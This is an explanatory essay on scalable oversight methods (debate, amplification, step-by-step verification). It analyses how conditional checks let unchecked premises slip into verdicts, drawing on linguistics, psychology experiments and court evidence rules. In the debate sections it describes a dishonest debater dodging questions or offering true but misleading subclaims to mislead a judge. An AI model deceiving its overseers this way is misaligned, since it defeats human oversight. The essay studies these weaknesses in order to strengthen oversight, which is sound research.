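# Conditional checks and smuggled premises in debate, amplification and step-by-step verification

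## What a conditional check proves

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research about supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for a person to check directly. Many of its methods use decomposition. A large claim is broken into smaller subclaims, and a judge answers small questions about them. The judge is the person or model whose answers decide the outcome. Very often the question is a conditional check, which means the judge decides whether a step follows, given that certain other claims hold. The claims a step relies on are its premises, whether or not anyone states them.

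A correct yes to a conditional check establishes that the conclusion follows from the premises. It doesn't establish that the premises are true, so the conclusion may still be false. A procedure built from such checks can therefore reach a false conclusion even when every answer is correct.

### Three procedures that ask small questions

In amplification, a person answers a hard question with the help of AI assistants that answer parts of it. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed doing this in a loop. A human expert thinks of a useful subquestion and a copy of the model answers it. After several rounds, the expert uses the subanswers to answer the original question. The model then trains on the answers that the expert and the copies produced together, which makes the copies more capable and lets the team answer harder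 questions. Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five algorithmic toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in place of the expert. Those experiments could not show whether people can split up messy real questions, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still lists which tasks decompose usefully as an open problem.

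In debate, as proposed in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements until a judge picks the winner. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. The debate follows a single line of argument, in which each statement answers the last, and the judge never sees the full tree of points and counterpoints. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports an experiment in which debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% but did not help weaker AI models acting as judges.

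In step-by-step verification, a checker judges each step of reasoning that a model has already written out. Older methods checked only the final answer. According to *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026), feedback on individual steps is now a standard tool for training verifiers, ranking candidate answers and reinforcement learning, though strong verifiers still have trouble finding the errors.

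All of these procedures need conditional questions because whoever answers a small question sees only a small part of the argument. The question states the rest as given. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a debate over a large change to a program. The critic says that one function returns a wrong value. The author traces the function, the critic objects to a single call to an outside library, the author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge now has to look up only one version number and doesn't need to read the rest of the program. The protocol's formal rules include the condition explicitly, since a debater claims that an answer is correct given correct answers to a list of narrower queries.

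Irving and colleagues have a cleaner example, in which a debater, Alice, says how many primes there are below some bound. If the bound is 1,000, she might claim 168 primes, with 95 in the lower half and 73 in the upper. The judge can confirm that 95 and 73 make 168 without examining a single prime. If Alice had claimed 170, split into 95 and 75, the addition would also have been correct. Her opponent, Bob, exposes that lie by naming the half with the wrong count. Alice then splits that half again, and they continue until one number is left, which the judge tests for primality without relying on any earlier count.

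### The soundness rule

A yes to the question "does B follow from A₁, …, Aₙ?" supports B only if the procedure discharges each of the premises A₁ to Aₙ. Each conditional check creates an obligation to verify every premise it takes as given. The procedure discharges that obligation by verifying the premise or by keeping it as a stated condition of the conclusion. A smuggled premise is one that the procedure treats as discharged although no step ever checked it.

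*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives a school algebra example of what happens without the rule. The problem states that x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. A model copies the fraction as 3/5, makes another mistake when it multiplies out, gets 5x = 9x − 20, and solves this to get x = 5. The last step follows correctly from the line before it, but the answer to the problem is 14. An accumulation error is a step like this one, which follows correctly from its premises when at least one of them is wrong. A judge who sees only the last two lines should approve it.

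Whether that step gets a tick or a cross depends on what a tick means, and published checkers define it differently. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for errors in reasoning about sound recordings, counts a step as locally valid if it follows from the context just before it and adds no unsupported observation or invalid inference. Its annotators still mark a step as wrong if it treats an earlier error as fact and builds on it. If one step falsely reports a dog bark and a later step picks an answer because of the bark, the later step gets a cross, and the label records the original mishearing as the source of the fault.

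A prompt in *NeuReasoner* (2026) is less clear on this point. It instructs a model to test each step for local validity, and it lists conclusions that do not follow from the previous step as one kind of error. It then instructs the model to consider only whether each statement is false. The step x = 5 is locally valid but false, so either verdict would fit the prompt.

Verification has to stop somewhere, so every method accepts some base claims without checking them. You et al. explicitly take the statements in the problem as their base claims and assume that some external mechanism has validated them. This division of labour is reasonable provided that mechanism exists. Otherwise the base claims are smuggled premises, because nothing has checked them.

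### The lookup function

Suppose an AI system has written a function that fetches customer records, and claims that the function returns the right record for every request. The function receives a list of customer numbers, finds the requested number by binary search, and returns the record that belongs to that position. Binary search looks at the middle entry of a list, throws away the half that cannot contain the number, and repeats the procedure on what remains. It needs a sorted list. Several other parts of the program call the function, each with a list of its own, and every requested number is somewhere in its list. (The phrase "the item" in the first question below takes that for granted. It is a presupposition, something that any direct answer to a question accepts.)

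The judge gets two questions. Given that the lists are sorted, does binary search find the item? Given the right position, is the right record returned? The judge correctly answers yes to both.

But one caller passes unsorted lists. Suppose the list is 2, 9, 5, 14, 20 and the request is for customer 9. The search starts at the middle entry, 5. Since 9 is larger than 5, the search discards everything to the left, including the 9, and reports that customer 9 doesn't exist.

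| Stage | Answer | What the answers so far establish | Obligations still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any question | – | Nothing | The whole claim |
| Given sorted lists, does the search find the item? | Yes | If every list is sorted, the search finds the right position | Every list is sorted |
| Given the right position, is the right record returned? | Yes | If every list is sorted, the function returns the right record | Every list is sorted |
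| Does every caller pass sorted lists? (nobody asks) | Would be no | The conditional result above, and nothing stronger | Verification has failed; only a stated condition can settle it |

The second question creates an obligation to show that the position is right. The first answer meets that obligation only if the lists are sorted, so this assumption carries over into the next row. A procedure that stops after two questions and reports the claim as verified has smuggled in the premise that the lists are sorted.

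Nobody misjudged anything in the lookup function example, and a better judge would have given the same two answers. Discussions of decomposition tend to focus on the judge's errors, which are a justified concern. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that current oversight protocols assume a single person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly, and that one misjudged piece of evidence can invalidate a whole assessment that cites it.

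### Two ways to discharge a premise

The direct way is to verify the premise. Someone asks the third question, checks the callers and fixes the bad one. Often the new answer is also conditional. A caller may pass sorted lists provided that the import script sorts them, so someone must then check the import script. This can repeat many times, but it has to end at something the judge can check outright or at an openly declared base claim.

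The alternative is to keep the premise as a condition of the conclusion. "The function returns the right record for every request whose list is sorted" is true, even of the program with the bad caller. It is weaker than the original claim but still useful. Programmers often document such conditions, and whoever uses the function must then check them. The condition must stay attached, because anyone who later shortens the sentence to "the function returns the right record" in a summary smuggles in the premise, perhaps without having seen the original questions.

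Mathematicians have worked with retained conditions for generations. A great many proofs depend on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is true, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*. In 1976 Gary Miller gave a test for whether a number is prime and proved that it is always fast and correct if a generalised form of the hypothesis holds. Mathematicians could accept Miller's theorem without believing the hypothesis, because the theorem included it as a condition. The fact that the condition was unproven was not evidence against the conclusion that fast primality tests exist, which Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena proved in 2002 using a different test and no such assumption.

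On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. He wrote it in Lean, software that checks every step of a proof and can list the assumptions behind it. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no unproved assumption added. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions, which is the form Miller needed, so his result no longer needs the condition it has carried for half a century.

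The condition cannot be removed from every result. Christopher Hooley's 1967 proof of Artin's conjecture, another statement about primes, assumes the hypothesis for a wider class of functions, and unwire.hk notes that the new proof does not extend to all the broader versions. The narrower and wider assumptions are both called the "generalised Riemann hypothesis". The claim that someone verifies has to be the same claim that the step used, because a procedure that matched premises to proofs by name would wrongly treat Hooley's condition as proved.

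### Premises that are allowed to be false

Reasoning from a false premise can still be valid, and proof by contradiction depends on it. To show that the square root of 2 is not a fraction, we assume that it is and write it as a/b in lowest terms. Then a² = 2b², so a is even, say a = 2c. Substituting gives b² = 2c², so b is even too. But a fraction with an even top and bottom is not in lowest terms, so the assumption leads to a contradiction.

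A judge who checked the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational one step at a time would correctly answer yes to each conditional check, even though every step rests on a false premise. The proof is sound because its result keeps that premise as a condition. The result is that if the square root of 2 were a fraction in lowest terms, that fraction would not be in lowest terms. This whole conditional is true, and it is enough to rule out the premise. It would be a mistake to take "b is even" from the middle of the proof and use it elsewhere as a fact about some number b.

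Proof by cases can also use a false premise. In 1914 J. E. Littlewood proved that the number of primes up to x rises above and falls below a standard approximation infinitely often as x grows. One half of his proof assumes that the Riemann hypothesis is false, and the other half assumes that it is true. One of these assumptions must be false, and for more than a century nobody has known which. The theorem holds either way because both halves reach the same conclusion and the two cases cover every possibility.

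That last clause is also a premise. A proof by cases doesn't have to verify the assumption behind each case, but it must show that the cases cover every possibility, and it fails if one is missing. The *NeuReasoner* prompt lists dropped cases among the errors to flag and gives the example of assuming without proof that x is positive. For the lookup function, a proof by cases would have to cover both sorted and unsorted lists, and the unsorted case cannot be proved.

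### When two claims each assume the other

Suppose the program keeps its customer list in two places, a file on disk and a working copy in memory. It loads the copy from the file at startup and writes it back at shutdown, without changing the order either time. If we ask whether the copy is sorted given that the file is, the correct answer is yes. The answer is also yes if we ask whether the file is sorted given that the copy is. Someone keeping careless track of the premises would mark both as proven, even though each answer assumes the other premise.

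If the list was out of order on the day of installation, both versions have been out of order ever since. Together, "if A then B" and "if B then A" rule out only the case where one claim is true and the other false. Both claims could still be false, so the two conditionals don't prove either one.

A judge who sees one question at a time can't detect this kind of circle, because neither question has anything wrong with it. The checker's prompt in *NeuReasoner* includes an instruction to ignore circular reasoning because it is "a separate check". That is reasonable as long as someone runs the separate check. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) runs it mechanically. Its system rewrites a model's reasoning as a numbered sequence of steps and lists the premises of each one, and a program then checks that every premise is either part of the problem's stated context or the result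 of an earlier step. No circle can pass this check, since at least one claim in it would have to depend on a later step.

Some sound arguments look circular until each claim has a date. For example, a file is sorted after today's shutdown if it was sorted after yesterday's, and the same holds for every earlier day. This is mathematical induction, and the only claim left to check is that the file was sorted at installation, which inspecting the original file would settle.

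### Two reliable checks and one unchecked premise

Judges make mistakes, but their error rate doesn't cover everything that can go wrong. Suppose that a yes to either of the two lookup questions is right 99% of the time, and that the errors are independent. Both answers are then right with probability 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. This is the confidence in the claim "if the lists are sorted, the function returns the right record". It doesn't account for the chance that the lists are unsorted, so a report would be wrong to give it as the confidence in the function.

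Someone who has not yet looked at the callers might put the chance that all lists are sorted at 60%. The argument establishes the claim only if both answers are right and the premise is true. If these are independent, the probability of that is 0.98 × 0.60, or about 59%, and it stays between 58% and 60% whatever the correlations. The claim could be somewhat more probable, because a caller with an unsorted list might happen to request only numbers that the search still finds, but the argument gives no reason to think so.

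Better judges hardly raise the figure, which reaches 59.9% if each answer is 99.9% reliable and 60% if the judges are infallible. Asking the third question helps far more. A yes that is also right 99% of the time would raise the figure to 97%, and a no would expose the bad caller.

Guarantees about error rates have the same limit. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a protocol in which a person accepts a model's answer only on the basis of passed checks. Its guarantees depend on bounds on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check wrongly. Both bounds apply to checks that somebody runs, so they don't account for questions that nobody asks.

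The method of You and colleagues does include the premises in its calculation. It scores a step by averaging over the possible combinations of sound and unsound premises, weighting each combination by its probability. For the lookup function, where the only doubtful premise is that the lists are sorted, the average is 0.98 × 0.60 plus 0.40 times whatever support the claim has without that premise. If that support is zero, the result is again 59%. But the method takes the probabilities of base claims, including the 60%, from outside. If that premise is entered as certain, the same formula returns 98%.

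## How a question's wording hides an unchecked premise

People rarely record an unchecked premise as certain on purpose. Usually a judge has answered a question that contains the premise, and whoever keeps the record assumes the answer confirms the premise too.

### A conditional answer in an unconditional record

Let X be the claim that every list is sorted, and Y the claim that the search finds the right position for every request. The judge's yes about binary search means "if X, then Y". The record-keeper then ticks a line that reads "binary search finds the item", which means Y without the condition X.

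| Is every list sorted (X)? | Is every search right (Y)? | Possible if "if X, then Y" is true? | Possible if Y is true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | No |

The last two columns differ only in the bottom row. That row is the program with the bad caller, in which some list is unsorted and some search goes wrong. The record excludes this case even though the judge never ruled it out. An accurate entry would read "Y if X; nobody has checked X".

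The phrase "given that" makes this slip easy because it can introduce either a supposition, as in a geometry exercise, or an established fact, as in "given that it's raining, take an umbrella". A judge who reads "given the right position, is the right record returned?" may think somebody has confirmed the position, when the person who wrote the question was only supposing it. Neither of them will discover the misunderstanding unless the question also states who checked the premise and how.

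### Premises inside "which", "when" and "why"

A question can include an unchecked premise without using the words "given that". Suppose the question is "Which routine sorts the lists before the search?" The judge finds a sorting routine in the import script and names it. The answer is helpful, but in giving it the judge also accepts that some routine sorts all the lists. "When does the program sort the lists?" and "Why are the callers' lists always sorted?" have the same effect, since the judge accepts the premise by giving any time or reason.

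Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021), in *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, looked at how often the questions people really ask contain an unverifiable premise. Two of them examined 100 unanswerable Google searches, all with a question word such as "who" or "when", and agreed that 30 contained a presupposition that could not be confirmed from the accompanying Wikipedia article. These presuppositions came from ordinary wording, with the question word itself carrying 19 of them, the word "the" 10, and a verb like "discover" one.

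Philosophers disagree about what happens to a sentence when its presupposition fails. Bertrand Russell held that "The king of France is bald" is false, because it contains the false claim that France has a king. P. F. Strawson replied in "On Referring" (1950) that a sentence about a king who doesn't exist can be neither true nor false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) uses this idea to define presupposition. One sentence presupposes another if the second is true whenever the first is either true or false. If a program has no sort routine, then on Strawson's account neither "yes" nor "no" correctly answers "Does the sort routine run before every search?"

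Presuppositions also survive changes that remove a sentence's ordinary consequences. Linguists call this projection. "The import script has stopped sorting the lists" implies that the script doesn't sort them now, and presupposes that it once did. If we change the sentence to "has not stopped", ask "Has it stopped?", or begin "If it has stopped", we remove the claim about the present but keep the claim about the past. Phrasing a claim as a question therefore doesn't protect against an unchecked premise, because a judge who merely considers whether the script has stopped sorting has probably accepted that it used to sort.

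### What survives an "if"

Conditional checks are built around "if", so it matters which presuppositions of the individual clauses carry over to the whole sentence. According to *Presuppositions of Compound Sentences* (Karttunen, 1973), a sentence of the form "if A, then B" presupposes everything A presupposes, plus everything B presupposes that A doesn't entail. "If baldness is hereditary, then all of Jack's children are bald" therefore presupposes that Jack has children, but "If Jack has children, then all of Jack's children are bald" doesn't.

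The question "If the program has a sort routine, does the sort routine run before every search?" leaves open whether the program has a sort routine. The question "If the lists are long, does the sort routine run before every search?" assumes that it has one, because long lists don't entail a sort routine. Both are conditional checks, but the second has two premises and states only one. A record-keeper who copies the "if" clause as the full list of premises will miss the unstated one.

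Karttunen then found that the rule also had to account for background beliefs. In "If this list came through the import script, its sort order has stayed the same", the second half presupposes that the list had a sort order. If a judge believes that the script sorts everything it handles, that belief and the "if" clause together entail the presupposition, so the sentence takes nothing further for granted. For a judge without that belief, the sentence still presupposes that the list had a sort order. The same sentence can therefore leave different judges with different premises to check, and somebody also needs to check the first judge's belief about the script.

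### How hearers supply what is missing

Ordinary conversation would be impossible if people challenged every presupposition. Stalnaker (1973), in *Presuppositions*, argued that presupposing is mainly something people do, and that sentences have presuppositions only derivatively. A speaker presupposes something when he acts as if he takes it for granted and expects his audience to recognise that he does. Presuppositions can include the suppressed premises of an argument. Unlike Strawson, Stalnaker allowed that a statement may be true or false even when its presupposition is false. The record is the same on either account, because a judge who answers the question hasn't examined its presupposition.

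Stalnaker's later paper *Common Ground* (2002) describes the shared background of a conversation as what everyone accepts for its purposes and believes that the others accept too. Acceptance is broader than belief and includes what people grant for the sake of argument. This is a hazard in a long verification. If a judge granted an hour ago that the lists are sorted, that premise is now mixed in with facts that somebody has confirmed, and nothing in the common ground marks the difference.

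Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, explained that when someone says something that requires a missing presupposition, the presupposition normally comes into existence at that moment if nobody objects. He called this the rule of accommodation and contrasted it with baseball, where a batter needs four balls to walk to first base, and the count doesn't change to four if he walks after three. A verification record should work like the baseball score, since otherwise any step could create the premises it needs. Lewis also observed that each of two debaters tries to get the other to presuppose parts of his case.

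Accommodation is often reasonable. In an example that Stalnaker discusses, Alice says she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob didn't know she had a sister, but he believes it at once because Alice is an authority on her own family. When an AI system writes both the program and the questions about it, the judge can't rely on the system's authority in this way, because the review is meant to establish whether the system's claims are reliable.

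Stalnaker also discusses Kai von Fintel's example of a daughter who tells her father she forgot to mention that she and her fiancé are moving to Seattle. The father may well believe that she is engaged, but he would have expected her to tell him that separately. The premise that the lists are sorted is more like the engagement than the sister. The whole verdict depends on it, so it needs its own question.

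### Premises that change after the check

Sometimes a judge checks a premise, but a later step relies on a stronger claim than the one the judge verified. Suppose the judge examines the website's code, which makes most of the requests, and confirms that it passes sorted lists. This is recorded as "callers pass sorted lists". A later step takes it to mean "every caller passes a sorted list", and the unsorted list comes from a caller the judge never examined. Verifying a stronger claim than the step needs would be harmless, because a proof that every list in the company is sorted would cover the callers too. The verified claim has to entail the one the step uses, but the two don't have to be identical.

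A condition can also get lost. Suppose the judge confirms that the billing program passes a sorted list provided that the import script has run, and someone files the result under "billing list sorted". Attributions disappear in the same way. Karttunen classed verbs of saying as "plugs", which block the presuppositions of whatever follows them. Writing "The documentation says that the sort routine runs nightly" doesn't commit the writer to there being a sort routine, but leaving out "the documentation says" in a summary does.

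The hardest case to spot is a word that changes its meaning. Suppose a caller stores customer numbers as text and sorts them character by character, so 2, 5, 9, 14 and 20 come out as 14, 2, 20, 5, 9. A judge who checks whether the list is sorted can correctly say yes, because it is in text order. But the search compares numbers. When it looks for customer 9, it starts at the middle entry, 20, finds that 9 is smaller, and discards the right half, where the 9 is. The check and the step both use the word "sorted", so comparing their wording would not reveal the difference in meaning.

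### When neither yes nor no will do

A judge asked whether binary search finds the item given that the lists are sorted must answer yes, even if the judge knows about the caller with the unsorted list, because the conditional is true. Answering "no" in protest would be wrong and might lead a programmer to try to repair a search that works. But a judge who can only answer yes or no cannot report the unsorted list, which would change the overall verdict.

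A question can also presuppose something false. If a program has no sort routine, a judge may answer no to "Does the sort routine run before every search?", meaning that there isn't one. The reader will probably think the routine exists but doesn't always run before a search. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many theorists distinguish a negation that keeps the presupposition from one that rejects it. The reader can't tell from a bare "no" which one the judge intended.

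A third answer, "the question assumes something unverified", solves this if the judge also has to name the assumption. Naming it records a claim that still has to be proved, which someone else can then work on. The judge can give this answer without knowing that the assumption is false, as long as nobody has shown it to be true. For conditional checks, the judge should add the flag to the yes or no, because replacing that answer would lose the useful information that the search works on sorted lists. Nearly every question assumes something, so the judge also needs a list of declared base claims that require no flag.

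Verification also needs a rule for how a flagged answer affects the overall result. Logicians have two standard schemes for handling a missing truth value, both due to Stephen Kleene. Suppose a claim holds only if two checks both come out yes. With one yes and one flag, both schemes leave the claim unsettled rather than counting the flag as a yes. With one no and one flag, Kleene's weak scheme still leaves the claim unsettled, while his strong scheme makes it false, because it fails however the flag is resolved. The strong scheme suits verification better because there is no need to check a flagged premise when the claim has already failed.

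Readers seem to prefer a reply that names a question's unverifiable assumption to one that only calls the question unanswerable. Kim and colleagues found a clear preference for the former when five people compared pairs of possible replies to 100 questions with failed presuppositions. Somebody else had already found the assumption, so the result doesn't show that these people would have found it themselves. *If We May De-Presuppose* (Roy Dipta and Ferraro, 2025) instead rewrites the question in advance, asking whether there was an Oscar in 1928 before asking which film won it.

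### What witnesses take from a question

Psychologists have measured how often people accept a premise contained in a question. *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (Loftus, 1975) describes an experiment by Loftus and Zanni in which 100 students watched a short film of a car accident and then filled in a questionnaire. Half of them read questions such as "Did you see the broken headlight?" The others read "Did you see a broken headlight?" Three of the six critical items were not in the film. For those three, 15% of the answers were yes when the question used "the" and 7% when it used "a".

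The students could also answer "I don't know". For items that weren't in the film, they did so 38% of the time after "a", but only 13% of the time after "the", which assumes more. Loftus later summarised the experiment as showing that "the" produced more reports of having seen something whether or not it was in the film. The original figures don't support this for items that were in the film, where 17% said yes after "the" and 20% after "a".

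One experiment in Loftus's paper separates the effect of mentioning an object from the effect of presupposing it. She showed 150 students a film, shot from inside a car, that ended in a collision with a baby carriage. One group then answered five questions with false presuppositions, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?", though the film showed no school bus. Another group answered direct questions like "Did you see a school bus in the film?", and a control group answered neither kind. All three groups also answered 40 filler questions. A week later, everyone answered the direct questions. The control group said yes to 8.4% of them, the group that had already answered them to 15.6%, and the false-presupposition group to 29.2%. Mentioning the objects therefore accounts for about a third of the increase from the control group to the false-presupposition group, though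 even in the latter about 70% of answers were not yes.

The effect also depends on who supplies the false detail. Dodd and Bradshaw (1980), in *Leading Questions and Memory Pragmatic Constraints*, showed 106 students slides of a staged accident and later asked about four objects that were not in them. Students who had read neutral questions reported an average of 0.43 objects, and those who had read questions presupposing the objects reported 0.94. When the instructions attributed the same questions to the lawyer of the driver who caused the accident, the average was 0.54. In a second experiment, the false details came from an eyewitness account, and students could wrongly report up to three objects. They reported an average of 0.58 after an account without false details, 1.11 when a bystander supplied the details, and 0.78 when the guilty driver did.

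The suspicious source did not produce significantly more errors than the control condition in either experiment. But its average was slightly higher in both, and with fewer than 40 people in each group, a small effect could have gone undetected. This is encouraging for debate, because the judge knows that each side wants to win. It is less encouraging when the questions come from an impersonal template that gives nobody a reason to be suspicious.

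Davis and Schiffman (1985), in *The influence of the wording of interrogatives*, tested the effect of wording outside the laboratory. When a sudden disability kept an instructor from his classes, they had a replacement ask the students about the absent instructor's appearance. Wording that falsely presupposed some personal attribute produced more wrong recollections, in line with the earlier work. It also produced more uncertain ones, whereas "the" had reduced uncertainty in Loftus and Zanni's experiment. So it isn't clear whether a false presupposition makes people more or less willing to admit doubt.

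More recent work also supports the finding that misleading information can change what witnesses report. *The misinformation effect* (Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, 2025) describes an online replication of a 1978 study by Loftus, Miller and Burns. Participants watched a video of a car accident and later received statements from supposed fellow witnesses. Those who were misled reported the correct road sign less often than controls did. Because the misinformation came in statements rather than questions, the result provides little evidence about the difference between "the" and "a".

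All these people were recalling something they had seen, most of them only once. A judge who doubts that a program has a sort routine can open the program and look.

### How many animals did Moses take on the Ark?

Another group of experiments is closer to the case of a judge who already knows enough to reject the premise. In 1981 Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most answered "two", although they knew that the Ark was Noah's. This error became known as the Moses illusion. The participants were under no time pressure, and the researchers had warned them that some questions might contain mistakes.

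The usual explanation is that people check a question for a rough match with what they remember, and Moses is close enough to Noah. Few people would miss the error if the question named Richard Nixon instead. If judges read the same way, they should be more likely to overlook "sorted by date" in place of "sorted by number" than an absurd premise. Felix Speckmann and Christian Unkelbach reported in 2021, from four experiments with 914 participants, that the illusion persists in multiple-choice questions and that large payments for correct answers reduce it only slightly.

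Still, these were trivia questions, and the false name had no bearing on the number of animals. A judge checking an argument is given the step to examine and can reread it, and a false premise there may change the conclusion. We can't infer from the experiments how often such a judge would miss one. The experiments are even less relevant when someone records a conditional answer as unconditional, because the judge makes no mistake in that case.

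### How courts handle assumed facts

Suppose a lawyer asks a witness "How fast was the defendant driving when he ran the red light?" before anyone has testified that he ran it. Opposing counsel can object that the question assumes facts not in evidence. If the judge agrees, the lawyer has to start with the missing premise and ask what colour the light was. Under US Federal Rule of Evidence 103, a party that fails to object in time generally loses the right to challenge the ruling on appeal. This resembles Lewis's rule, in which a presupposition stands unless somebody objects, but a trial has an opponent with the knowledge and motive to object.

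Courts allow lawyers to ask expert witnesses openly conditional questions. For example, a doctor may say what probably caused a death, assuming that the patient had a fever the day before. The doctor's answer remains conditional, and California's standard instructions for civil juries tell jurors to consider whether the assumed facts are true when they decide how much weight to give it.

Federal Rule 104(b) covers evidence that is relevant only if some other fact is true. The drafters' example is a spoken warning, which cannot show that a person had notice of a danger unless that person heard it. The party offering the evidence must supply enough proof to support a finding that the other fact exists. The judge may admit the evidence on the condition that this proof comes later.

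The Supreme Court explained the standard in *Huddleston v. United States* (1988). Huddleston stood trial for selling stolen videotapes, and prosecutors wanted to show that he had also offered suspiciously cheap televisions for sale. That evidence was relevant only if the televisions were stolen too. The Court held that the trial judge could admit it if a jury could reasonably find it more likely than not that they were stolen, even if the judge was not convinced. If the side offering such evidence never supplies the promised proof, the judge must tell the jury to disregard the evidence that depended on it.

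The rule makes one party responsible for the premise and specifies what happens if that party fails. Its weakness is that jurors remember what they have heard. A 2006 meta-analysis by Nancy Steblay and colleagues found that inadmissible evidence still influenced verdicts after judges told jurors to ignore it. A written verification record can do better if it shows which conclusions relied on each premise, because someone can then withdraw those conclusions when a premise fails.

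## The view that recursion and challenge will expose false premises

In a courtroom, the opposing lawyer has a reason to object to a question that assumes too much. Amplification and debate were meant to bring similar pressure to AI oversight, so that nobody would have to keep a separate list of unchecked premises. In amplification, premises become subquestions, each of which gets an answer. In debate, the judge looks only at what the debaters dispute, and a debater who knows that a premise is false can win by disputing it.

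### Amplification turns premises into questions

Ideally, amplification checks premises from the bottom up. The smallest questions assume nothing, their answers settle the premises of the questions one level up, and this continues until the top question has no unchecked premises left.

One of the toy tasks that Christiano and colleagues used partly illustrates this. The task is to find the distance from point x to point y in a network of one-way links. The procedure queries the system for the first point on the path from x to y. If the answer is z, it queries the distance from z to y and adds one. This calculation assumes that a link leads from x to z and that z lies on a shortest path from x to y. The procedure tests for the link directly and stops if there isn't one. It has no direct test for whether z lies on a shortest path, and if z is the start of a detour, the total can be too large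 even when the distance from z is correct. So whenever the system has to name a first point, it collects two candidates, queries the distance from each to y, and keeps the closer one. This makes the second premise true only gradually, as better candidates replace worse ones during training.

But nobody runs the whole tree of questions. The person asks a subquestion, and a trained model answers it without splitting it further. Each round of training uses only one level of decomposition, and the finished model may solve the problem in a completely different way. A premise therefore counts as settled because a model has answered it, and that answer is only as reliable as the model is on that kind of question.

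Amplification also checks only the premises that somebody asks about. If the person reviewing the lookup function doesn't think to ask whether the lists are sorted, no model will get the question. According to Irving and colleagues, basic amplification relies on a human to think of the subquestion that exposes a false answer, while debate gives that job to an AI system as capable as the one it questions. They suggested training amplification's questioner to look for inconsistencies too, which would remove most of this difference.

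### Debate examines only what someone disputes

The case for debate rests on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In an interview with Filan (2021), Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, said that one debater has the whole tree of an argument in mind while the other searches it for a flawed leaf. A leaf is a claim at the end of a branch that a person can check. If the search ends at a leaf with no flaw, Barnes said, that is evidence for the entire tree, but only if the opponent really is raising the relevant criticisms.

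Irving and colleagues gave this view mathematical support by showing that debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, even though the judge does only a quick calculation at the end. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An honest Alice wins if she can make an opening statement and then answer every possible reply from Bob, round after round, so that the judge's calculation comes out in her favour. Every problem in PSPACE can be restated as the question of whether Alice has such a strategy. By comparison, a judge who gets a single argument from one AI system can settle only problems whose solutions are quick to check.

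The proof gives both debaters unlimited computing power, so an honest debater can always work out which premise is false, however well the other side has hidden it. Irving and colleagues presented the result as an analogy and didn't expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, present the idea in its simplest form, using a circuit of logic gates that each compute one bit from two others. Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob either accepts them all or names one gate whose value doesn't follow from the two values that feed it. The judge reads Bob's choice, looks up three bits and decides. For a circuit of about a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits in total.

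The judge makes a purely conditional check here: given these two inputs, is this output right? The judge never checks the inputs themselves. The procedure is still sound, because each input is either part of the original problem or the output of another gate that Bob could have named. If Alice's final answer is wrong, some gate must have correct inputs and a wrong output, and an all-powerful Bob will name it. One check can therefore replace a million, provided that Bob could have found any false premise among them.

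The judge has to accept whatever the debaters don't dispute. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, which the debaters narrow down to one inference in category theory, a branch of abstract algebra. Both accept that a certain "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. Alice denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who doesn't know these terms can still see that the conclusion follows from the premises and rule against Alice. Alice can't then reject a premise, because she had said that this inference was the first mistake in the proof. But left adjoints are, strictly speaking, unique only "up to isomorphism", so one of the agreed premises isn't quite true as worded. The error does no harm here, but the judge had no way to notice it.

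### The 2020 debate rules

Between 2019 and 2020, Barnes, Paul Christiano and others at OpenAI tried out debates between people. They found that in free conversation the dishonest debater could dodge questions and steer attention away from the weak parts of an argument. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup*, therefore introduced a fixed structure, which Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, later revised. A debate under the revised rules goes like this:

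1. Both debaters answer the main question. Each supports the answer with a few subclaims, in the form of subquestions with answers.
2. Each debater may object to the other's subclaims and propose better answers.
3. The debaters choose one disputed subclaim, which becomes the topic of the next round. They leave the other branches alone.
4. The rounds continue until neither debater wants to go further. The judge decides the last round, and whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

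The judge decides which answer is better, not whether a claim is true. Barnes and Christiano made this change because truth can be ambiguous, and gave the example of whether the king of France is bald. An answer such as "France has no king" can beat both "yes" and "no", so a debater can reject a question's presupposition without having to call the claim true or false.

Objections deal with a false premise that Alice has stated. But she can also leave the premise out and offer only true subclaims that together mislead. To handle this, every round includes an extra question: "given the questions and answers provided in this round, which answer is better?" If Alice's subclaims don't support her answer, Bob can choose this question as the next round's topic and explain what is missing.

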